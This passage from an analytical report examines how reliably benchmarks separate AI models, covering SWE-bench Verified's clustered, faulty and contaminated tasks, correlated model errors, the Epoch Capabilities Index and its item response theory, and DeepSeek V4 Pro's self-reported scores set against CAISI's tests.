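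This method needs many clusters, and SWE-bench Verified has few. According to *GYROval* (2026), econometricians have found that clustered standard errors come out too small with fewer than about 50 clusters. Simpler methods also work poorly with so few. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) ran Qwen3.6 in two set-ups and found that one solved 17.2 percentage points more of the benchmark. Resampling whole repositories gave a 95 percent interval of 9.6 to 20.1 points. But when the set-ups were compared within each of 11 repositories, one did better in six, the other did better in none, and they tied in five. Six wins out of six would be significant in a single test, but after Holm's correction the p-value was 6.25 percent, just short of significance.

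As with the MMLU subjects, clustering matters only if we go beyond the benchmark and treat the 12 projects as a sample of software in general. That assumption is generous, because the projects are all popular and all written in one language.

### Errors that models share

Different models also tend to fail the same tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) compared seven recent models from five companies on SWE-bench Verified. Of their 994 failures, 448 were on the 64 tasks that none of them solved. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) looked at 19 coding agents, each a model combined with software that lets it read files and run code. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved and 29 that every agent solved.

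This agreement helps paired comparisons only up to a limit, because a model's result on the same task varies between attempts. In a smaller experiment with two Llama models and repeated attempts, Shi and Assunção attributed 53 percent of the variation in outcomes to task difficulty, 42 percent to chance between attempts, and only 4.6 percent to one model being better suited to particular tasks. Repeating each task reduces the variation from chance, but the tasks still come from only 12 repositories.

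On multiple-choice tests, researchers can also see whether models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, averaged over every pair of models. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guesses among three wrong answers. Among 349 models answering 12,032 questions, it was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent expected from random guesses.

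Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Many of the models in the study are now old, but later work on frontier models found the same thing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. The errors of frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, while the correlation between the errors of frontier and open-weight models was 0.07.

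These shared errors can make models look equal when one AI model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as correct. Each judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed.

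Suppose a judge is right on 80 percent of questions, a strong model on 90 percent and a weak one on 70 percent. For simplicity, assume that each gets right everything a less accurate one gets right, and that when a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If the judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own, it scores the strong model at 80 + 0.6 × 10 = 86 percent and the weak one at 70 + 0.6 × 20 = 82 percent, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 4. SWE-bench Verified avoids this error because programs, not models, do the grading.

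### Several benchmarks with similar tasks

Companies often cite several benchmark results to support a claim that they have caught up. Several results are more convincing than one only to the extent that the benchmarks could have disagreed. The design effect applies here too, so k results with an average correlation of r give as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six frontier judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.44 gave as much information as 6 / 3.2, or about 1.9, independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families gave as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes.

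The SWE-bench site lists several leaderboards, including the original benchmark (2,294 tasks), Lite (300), Verified (500) and Bash Only (500). Lite and Verified are subsets of the original, and Bash Only runs every model on the Verified tasks inside the same software. A model that matched or trailed a rival on all four would therefore have done so on one pool of bugs from 12 Python projects. The site's Multilingual benchmark, with 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages, would add more independent evidence.

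### Faulty tests

A fault in a task affects every model that attempts it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons, one of which is that many of the hidden tests are unfair.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). Some tests require details that aren't in the bug report. For example, one Pylint task fails any solution that doesn't contain a function called "get_annotation", although a correct repair could use another name. Other tests check for features that weren't requested in the report.

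The 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had earlier examined 40 of the 85 tasks that the five best submissions had all failed, and estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's tasks were faulty. OpenAI started from a longer list of difficult tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

Tasks that no model can pass shrink the gap between models' scores. If two models solve 90 and 80 percent of the sound tasks and both fail the faulty 16 percent, they score 75.6 and 67.2 percent overall, so a 10-point gap becomes 8.4 points.

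Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write stricter tests and applied them to 11,041 solutions from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 19.8 percent of them. The leading agent fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and from first place to fifth, and the spread among the original top five grew from 2.4 points to 4.2. Some of the new tests were themselves unfair, and Yu and colleagues corrected them for 53 tasks. When they strengthened the tests only for the other tasks, the average drop was 11.2 points instead of 14.6, still several times the spread at the top.

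### Solutions seen in training

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that the tasks or their solutions had appeared in models' training data. The projects and the developers' fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over 15 turns to see what they could recall. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini reproduced a task's description and the developers' fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

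Such recall can also help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning mentioned a feature that the hidden tests required but that Django added in a later version. CAISI's results suggest that other models benefit too. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 89.6 percent, so it failed about 51 of the 489 tasks. Even if all 11 tasks that CAISI leaves out were among the 82 that OpenAI found faulty, 71 faulty tasks would remain, and the model must have passed at least 20 of them. It may have guessed what the tests required, or remembered it.

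OpenAI showed that contamination exists but did not measure how much it raises scores. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by altering familiar features of the repositories while keeping the bugs and tests the same. Rewording the bug report hardly changed the scores. Changing how the project organised its files lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and changing names throughout the repository lowered them more. Unfamiliar names may also make code harder to work with, so the drop may not be due entirely to memorisation. But a few points is about the size of the gaps people cite when they say one model has caught up with another.

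According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier team found a different kind of leak. In 32.67 percent of successful repairs, the bug report or its comments contained the solution. Brand and Denain don't consider this a flaw, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix. Unlike a memorised fix, which helps only the models that have seen it, a suggested fix makes the task easier for every model.

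Leaked tasks can make unequal models look equal in two ways. Suppose model A can solve 80 percent of the tasks without having memorised them, model B can solve 70 percent, and a model always solves a task it has memorised.

| Memorised tasks, out of 500 | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| The same 200 by both models | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| The same 400 by both models | 96% | 94% | 2 points |
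| 167 by B alone | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| 100 by A alone | 84% | 70% | 14 points |

If both models have memorised the same tasks, only the remaining tasks can separate them, so the gap between their scores shrinks. If only the weaker model has memorised tasks, it can match the stronger model's score without any gain in ability. If only the stronger model has, the weaker one looks further behind than it is. OpenAI's probe included no Chinese models, so it doesn't show whether leaked tasks have made the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller or larger.

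Careful statistics do not detect this error. In the row where both models have memorised 400 tasks, they would disagree on about 38 of the remaining 100 if their successes there were independent. The 90 percent interval for the gap would run from about 0 to 4 points, so the models would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, even though A is 10 points better on tasks that neither has seen. Leaks reduce the number of tasks on which the models disagree, which makes the gap look both smaller and more precisely measured.

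Screening for leaks helps, but it makes scores harder to compare. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic looked for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the suspect problems out of its headline figures. Those figures are therefore not directly comparable with a rival's score on all 500 tasks. Benchmarks with unpublished tasks, such as CAISI's PortBench, avoid this problem. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on PortBench was 36 points, though it also tests a different skill, translating whole programs from one language to another.

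OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its public part has 731 longer tasks, and OpenAI's probe had found fewer and milder leaks there. The share of these tasks that frontier models solved rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. But SWE-Bench Pro also takes its tasks and tests from the history of existing projects, and it had similar faults. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review followed by a researcher's judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

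## The Epoch Capabilities Index: what one benchmark says about the rest

SWE-bench Verified covers one skill, so even a perfect comparison on it would not show how two models compare at mathematics or reading charts. The best argument for reading more into a single score is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this pattern to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The stronger this pattern is, the more we can infer about overall ability from a match on one benchmark.

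### Item response theory

Averaging percentages is a poor way to combine benchmarks, because some are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. Schools have the same problem when pupils sit different exams. Item response theory, which exam scorers developed, solves it by estimating the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

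P(success) = logistic(ability − difficulty) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a question in place of the rival model. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

Epoch AI applies the theory to whole benchmarks, so that the percentage score takes the place of the chance of success. Suppose two models have taken two benchmarks each:

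| Benchmark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73% | Not tested |
| Medium | 50% | 73% |
| Hard | Not tested | 50% |

Both models average 61.5 percent. In the one-parameter model, ln(p / (1 − p)) equals ability minus difficulty, where p is the score. This value is about 1 for a score of 73 percent and 0 for a score of 50 percent. Only differences between abilities and difficulties matter, so we can set Medium's difficulty to 0. Model A then has an ability of 0 and Model B an ability of 1. Easy has a difficulty of −1, since A's ability is 1 above it, and Hard has a difficulty of 1, since B's ability equals it.

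The fit also predicts the two missing scores, 27 percent for A on Hard and 88 percent for B on Easy. These would bring A's average to 50 percent and B's to 70 percent, so the apparent tie came from giving B the harder tests.

In this example, four scores determine four unknowns exactly. Real data contain more scores than unknowns, so a computer finds the values that fit them best. The example also shows a weakness, because the whole comparison depends on Medium, the only benchmark both models took. If B had trained on some of Medium's questions and would otherwise have scored 62 percent, its true lead would be about half as large.

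The two-parameter form lets benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models. It multiplies the difference by a slope:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−slope × (ability − difficulty))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
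| Expected score for a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Near the middle of the curve, each index point raises the expected score by a quarter of the slope, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML and about 5 on ARC-AGI. Two models with scores within 10 percentage points could therefore be 5 index points apart if the benchmark is WeirdML, but only about 2 apart if it is ARC-AGI.

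How much a question reveals about a model's ability also depends on p, the model's chance of answering it correctly. In the two-parameter form, the information a question provides is slope² × p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50 percent and about a fifth as large at 95 percent. So when two models both score 95 percent on an old benchmark, the match is weak evidence that they are equally able.

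In the one-parameter form, the ability estimate depends only on how many questions a model gets right. The two-parameter form weights each correct answer by its question's slope, so *Position* (2025) warns that two models with the same accuracy can receive different estimates. According to AI Engineer (2026), a speaker at a 2026 conference gave an example in which Claude Opus 4.1 answered 245 of 337 questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 247, but Gemini's estimated ability was almost one standard deviation higher. Whether that gap is a real difference between the models or an error depends on how well the analyst knows the slopes.

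### How Epoch AI builds the index

According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used, and on which models do not yet score close to the maximum. The benchmarks it uses include GPQA Diamond (hard science questions), FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), SWE-bench Verified and several tests of computer use. Epoch AI leaves out Arena-style ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

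The results come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and model developers. The index does not fill in missing scores or count them against a model, so if a developer reports only its model's best results, the model's index score will be too high. Epoch AI expects its own tests to reduce this bias because it publishes the results whatever the outcome. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to enter the index, and the index then uses all of that model's scores.

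*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers helped write, introduced the approach. The current version uses the two-parameter form and a Bayesian fit, which starts with broad assumptions about every unknown and keeps the combinations of values that are plausible given the scores. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

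Each score comes with a 90 percent credible interval, a range that contains the model's ability with 90 percent probability if the assumptions are right. The table shows some intervals Epoch AI published for models from late 2025. The last column converts each interval's width into time, using Epoch AI's estimate that the leading score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

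| Model | Index score | 90% interval | Width in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5–159.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 148.8–157.2 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.3 | 139.8–153.2 | 11.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 | 3.6 |

The intervals are wide compared with the gaps people argue about, such as the average seven-month lag that Epoch AI estimates for Chinese models behind American ones. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 1.4 points below Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the two errors were independent, the 90 percent interval for that gap would run from Kimi leading by about 2 points to Claude leading by about 4.5. The data therefore don't establish an American lead, but they also don't rule out a lead of about four months of progress.

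That calculation is rough because both scores depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty, so their errors are not independent. The two anchor models also have no interval, since Epoch AI fixes their scores. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that the Bayesian fit, new in 2026, allows direct comparisons. The fit produces thousands of plausible sets of values, each with a score for every model. An analyst can run the Bayesian counterpart of an equivalence test by counting how often, across these sets, the two models' scores differ by less than a chosen margin.

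The intervals are probably still too narrow for models with unusual strengths. The fit treats each departure from a model's expected score as independent noise. But if a model does better than expected on one programming benchmark because its maker concentrated on programming, it will probably do better than expected on the others too. Together, those results carry less information than independent results would, as do tasks from the same repository on SWE-bench Verified.

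### How closely benchmarks agree

In 2025 Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then the sum uncorrelated with the first that explains the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive, and the main ones were similar in size, from 0.19 for FrontierMath's hardest problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it works much like an overall average. Epoch AI calls it general capability.

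The second component was much smaller, and its size was only borderline significant compared with components from random data. It gave positive weight to tests of long tasks on a computer and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

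For this analysis, Epoch AI filled the many gaps in the data using the scores of the five most similar models. This probably made the benchmarks look more alike than they are, because it gives a model typical results on any benchmark where it hasn't been tested.

A later analysis by Epoch AI avoided filling gaps by comparing only benchmarks with at least five models in common. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Correlations between individual benchmarks and the index ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90, but these are partly circular because the index includes those benchmarks.

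All these correlations depend on which models are compared. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and as Epoch AI points out, models separated by years differ on almost any task. A claim that one company has caught up with another concerns models that are much closer together. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with general ability across all models, so that ability accounts for 64 percent of the variance in scores and other factors for 36. Among models whose abilities are only half as spread out, ability contributes a quarter as much variance, 16 instead of 64, while the other factors still contribute 36. The correlation falls to √(16/52), or about 0.55.

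Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores agree. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives most results, so a company cannot easily improve one without improving the others. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and scores rise together because companies work on all of them at once. Both worlds would produce similar correlations. But in the contingent world, a company could match the frontier on one famous benchmark by working on that skill alone, and the usual correlation would then be a poor guide to its model's other scores. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent world.

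### What a match implies

Let r be the correlation between a benchmark and general ability, and measure both in standard deviations from the average model. If the relationship is a straight line with normally distributed errors, then

ability = r × score + error

where the error has a variance of 1 − r². When two models have the same score, the r × score parts cancel, and the difference in ability is the difference between two independent errors. Its standard deviation is

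√(2(1 − r²))

For r = 0.8, this standard deviation is √0.72, or 0.85. The difference between two models picked at random has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, so the typical difference is 40 percent smaller between models with matching scores.

The right value of r is uncertain, but published figures suggest it is roughly 0.7 to 0.85. If the first component explains half the variation in a typical benchmark, r is √0.5, or 0.71. If two benchmarks correlate only because both reflect general ability, their correlation is r × r, so a median correlation of 0.73 implies an r of about 0.85. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used single benchmarks to predict METR's time horizons and explained a median of 62 percent of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.79. However, each benchmark shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

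| r | Basis | Standard deviation of the remaining difference | Chance that the models differ by more than 1 standard deviation | Share of an expected deficit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | Benchmark that agrees least with the index | 1.26 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.71 | First component | 1.00 | 32% | 50% |
| 0.80 | Close to the result for time horizons | 0.85 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.85 | Median correlation between benchmarks | 0.74 | 18% | 28% |
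| 0.90 | Median correlation with the index | 0.62 | 10% | 19% |

Among 19 models from the second half of 2025 with scores published by Epoch AI, the standard deviation is about 4.7 index points, so two models picked at random would typically differ by 6.6 points. If r is 0.8, two models with equal benchmark scores would typically differ by about 4 points on the index, or three and a half months of progress at the frontier. If r is 0.55, which is more realistic for a group of similar models, they would typically differ by 5.5 points, and the match would be weak evidence that their index scores are close.

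The last column of the table concerns models with a track record. Suppose that before the test, earlier evidence such as previous models or other benchmarks gave a model an expected ability of m. Its expected score is then r × m. If it scores b, the best estimate of its ability moves by r times the surprise:

m + r(b − r × m) = (1 − r²) × m + r × b

When two models have the same score b, the second term cancels, so the expected difference in their ability is (1 − r²) times the difference expected before the benchmark result. If a model was expected to be 10 index points behind its rival and then matched it on a benchmark with an r of 0.8, it should still be about 3.6 points behind. The expected lag shrinks from almost nine months to about three.

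This estimate assumes that the earlier evidence was so weak that each model's ability was still as uncertain as an average model's. If that uncertainty were half as large, 69 percent of the deficit would remain after the match, rather than 36 percent. With the original uncertainty, only 12 percent would remain if the two models matched on four benchmarks with independent errors. The calculation applies equally to an American company with a weak record and to a Chinese one.

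The same caution applies to a low score on one benchmark. If a model trails its rival by one standard deviation on a benchmark with an r of 0.8, and we know nothing else about either model, we should expect it to trail by 0.8 standard deviations in general ability, with the same standard deviation of 0.85 around that estimate. There is about a one in six chance that its general ability is equal to or better than its rival's.

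### When the ability estimates fail

The *Conclusion* of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on measuring AI argues that a score is a claim about an ability nobody can observe directly, and that exam scorers have a century of experience with such claims. The textbook presents the one-parameter and two-parameter forms as ways to link that hidden ability to a model's answers. But a sensible formula can still give inaccurate estimates, especially with few models.

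Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 nano with an index score of 138.8 and a FrontierMath score of 8 percent, and a version of GPT-5 mini with scores of 142.0 and 19 percent. Solving the two-parameter formula for these two results gives FrontierMath a slope of 0.32 and a difficulty of 147. If the FrontierMath scores had been 11 and 16 percent instead, the slope would be 0.14 and the difficulty 154. Changing each score by three percentage points therefore raises the benchmark's estimated difficulty by 7 points, or about six months of frontier progress.

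*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on data with known right answers. Exam boards usually have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions, but AI benchmarks have few models and often thousands of questions. The models' abilities may also bunch together at certain levels instead of following a normal curve.

The study took question difficulties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers under three forms of the theory. It then tested whether four estimation tools could recover the true values from those answers across 18,000 combinations of conditions. The tools were marginal maximum likelihood, the classic method for exams; Markov chain Monte Carlo, the kind of sampling Epoch AI uses; variational inference, a faster approximation; and a neural network method that Zhou,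 Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Lost in Benchmarks?*.

The classical tools could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle the size, but their rankings and their estimates for individual questions were unreliable when there were few AI models or when abilities did not follow a normal curve. In *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), Jiang and colleagues found that 30 AI models were too few to recover the properties of questions well. They advise analysts to generate artificial answers from their fitted statistical model, refit it to those answers, and check whether it recovers the original values. If it doesn't, the estimates from the real answers deserve no more trust than those from the artificial ones.

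*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimated question difficulty from 12 models and found that the estimates stayed stable when any one model was left out. The estimates could still be wrong, because leaving out one model does not correct an error that the other eleven share. The study also chose models with a wide range of ability, which makes difficulty easier to estimate than it would be with near-equal frontier models.

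These problems are probably less serious for the Epoch index than for a ranking based on thousands of individual questions. The index treats each of 41 benchmarks as a single question, covers more than a hundred models, and does not assume that abilities follow a normal curve. Uneven coverage is more of a problem. Epoch AI prioritises tests of frontier models, so smaller models have fewer results and wider intervals.

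Perfect scores are also a problem because the logistic formula would require infinite ability to produce them, so Epoch AI treats 100 percent as 99.9 percent. This gives log-odds of ln(0.999/0.001), or 6.9, while 99 percent would give 4.6. Neither choice is obviously right, and Tim H (2026) found in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the index.

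Critics also question whether a point means the same everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 140 to 150 should in theory be as impressive as one from 100 to 110. *General capability*, a 2026 essay, compares the index to IQ and argues that its intervals come from modelling assumptions. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) adds that every estimate may change when the set of models or questions does. A lead in index points, and any conversion of it into months, therefore depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data.

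### Uneven abilities behind one number

Suppose one model has an ability of 170 in mathematics and 160 in programming, and another has the reverse. An index that weighted the two skills equally would put both at 165. But on a programming benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.21, the first model would score about 26 percent and the second about 74 percent, despite their equal index scores.

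Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity to make such differences visible. For the first two, *Domain-specific ECI* keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates the model's ability using only the benchmarks in that field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported a general score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but despite its general lead it trailed Fable by 3 points in software engineering, one of the skills that companies pay for most, with 164 against 167.

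The general lead was also fragile. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if its own results do not.

One remedy is to estimate several abilities for each model instead of one. In multidimensional item response theory, questions draw on these abilities in different proportions. Analysts who use item response theory, as CAISI does in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, therefore have to choose how many abilities to estimate. Each extra ability adds unknowns to fit with the same limited data, which worsens the estimation problems that Jiang and colleagues describe.

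Training aimed at benchmarks can also bias the index. Epoch AI cites some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, and if so, the index understates the gap between open and closed models. Even a top score is weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two at the top of the index.

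## DeepSeek V4 Pro: one model, two sets of benchmarks

In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro, an open-weight model, along with its scores on 22 benchmarks. Those scores put it about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. CAISI tested V4 Pro the same month on nine benchmarks and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two sets of scores hardly contradict each other, since only two benchmarks appear in both. Most of the difference between the two conclusions comes from three tests that DeepSeek did not report.

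### What DeepSeek reported

The company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with three American and two Chinese models. The benchmarks cover factual knowledge, science, competition mathematics, programming, very long documents and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser.

V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 both have scores on 21 of the 22 benchmarks. V4 Pro leads on 8 and trails on 13. If the models were equally likely to win each benchmark, one or the other would win at least 13 about 38 percent of the time, so the count is weak evidence of a difference. On the 20 benchmarks scored as percentages, V4 Pro averages 1 point more than Opus 4.6, mainly because it wins by 14.5 points on a mathematics test and 11.7 on short factual questions. Against GPT-5.4, it leads on 6 of 17 benchmarks, ties on 1 and trails on 10, and its average score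 is 0.1 points lower.

Despite those averages, DeepSeek wrote that V4 Pro falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and that its development "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". It also called the model slightly worse than closed frontier models on public agent tests. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, took this as a concession that V4 Pro was comparable to models about half a year old.

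DeepSeek also tested V4 Pro on 30 programming tasks from its own engineers' work. V4 Pro passed 67 percent of them, compared with 47 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap to Opus 4.5 is one task. DeepSeek says that V4 Pro "significantly outperforms" Sonnet 4.5, but that 20-point lead is only 1.6 standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent.

The test conditions probably favoured V4 Pro somewhat. DeepSeek ran it on programming tasks in software the company had built, and gave it a special mathematics prompt that asked for a rigorous proof as well as an answer. The comparison with other models has no standard errors.

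### What CAISI found

CAISI grouped its nine benchmarks into five domains. The scores are percentages, and the last row combines them into one ability score per model.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
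| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | none |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| All | Ability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. PortBench, which CAISI built, and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are held-out benchmarks. Their tasks are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps those ARC-AGI-2 tasks private, though a few outside parties may have seen them.

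V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, a slightly higher share than in DeepSeek's own table. On the six benchmarks other than CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it averaged 0.7 points more than Opus 4.6, close to the 1-point lead in DeepSeek's figures. On the other three, it trailed Opus 4.6 by 14, 16 and 17 points. It trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 4 points on the first six and by 33 to 39 points on the other three.

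### What a 460-point gap means

CAISI calculated the ability scores with the one-parameter form of item response theory. A point means the same as on Arena's scale, so with a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). The 95 percent interval is 11 to 18 if the errors in the two scores are independent. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 199 points, so its odds are about 3 times V4 Pro's, with an interval of 2.5 to 3.9. V4 Pro's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, is just too small to be statistically significant.

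Odds of 14 to 1 mean that on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time, not that it solves 14 times as many tasks. The gap in average scores is smaller because some tasks are easy for both models and others are hard for both. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and V4 Pro's odds on them are 14 to 1, even, and 1 to 14. V4 Pro would solve 93, 50 and 7 percent of them, for an average of 50 percent. GPT-5.5 would solve 99.5, 93 and 50 percent, for an average of 81 percent. The actual scores on ARC-AGI-2 (46 and 79) and PortBench (44 and 78) are similar.

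The formula fits other benchmarks badly. GPT-5.5's overall odds of success are only 1.5 times V4 Pro's on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 times on FrontierScience. Differences in task difficulty could shrink a ratio of 14, but probably not that far. GPT-5.5's lead is more likely to be large in some skills and small in others, which can't be represented by a single ability score. The ±28 doesn't account for this, since the calculation uses only the benchmarks CAISI chose.

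### Tests that are too easy

V4 Pro is within 3 points of GPT-5.5 and ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. These results look like the best evidence for parity, but the tests have a ceiling effect. Even GPT-5.4 mini scores at least 90 percent on each, which leaves little room to separate stronger models.

When a model scores near the maximum, even a much stronger rival can lead by only a few points. A model that solves 96 percent of problems has odds of success of 24 to 1. A rival with odds 14 times as good would solve 99.7 percent, a lead of less than 4 points, or about two problems on the 58-problem SMT test. On a test where the weaker model solved 44 percent of equally difficult tasks, the same rival would solve about 92 percent. We would therefore expect close scores on the mathematics tests whether V4 Pro was equal to GPT-5.5 or far behind it.

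### Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results

A weaker model can match a stronger one on several benchmarks that have no ceiling, because models have different strengths. A company that tests its model on many benchmarks and publishes only the best results makes the same error as one that submits many versions to Arena.

For example, suppose a model trails its rival by 4.8 points on average, as V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 across CAISI's nine benchmarks. Suppose also that the gap varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 6 points, about what the same two models show in DeepSeek's table. A tie is then 0.8 standard deviations better than the weaker model's average result. On a normal curve, it matches or beats its rival on 21.2 percent of benchmarks. If the results are independent, the chance that it does so on at least k of n benchmarks is

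P = Σ C(n, j) × 0.212^j × 0.788^(n − j)

where the sum runs over every j from k to n, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j benchmarks from n.

| Benchmarks tested | At least 1 match | At least 3 | At least 5 | At least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 36% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 99% | 83% | 42% | 4% |
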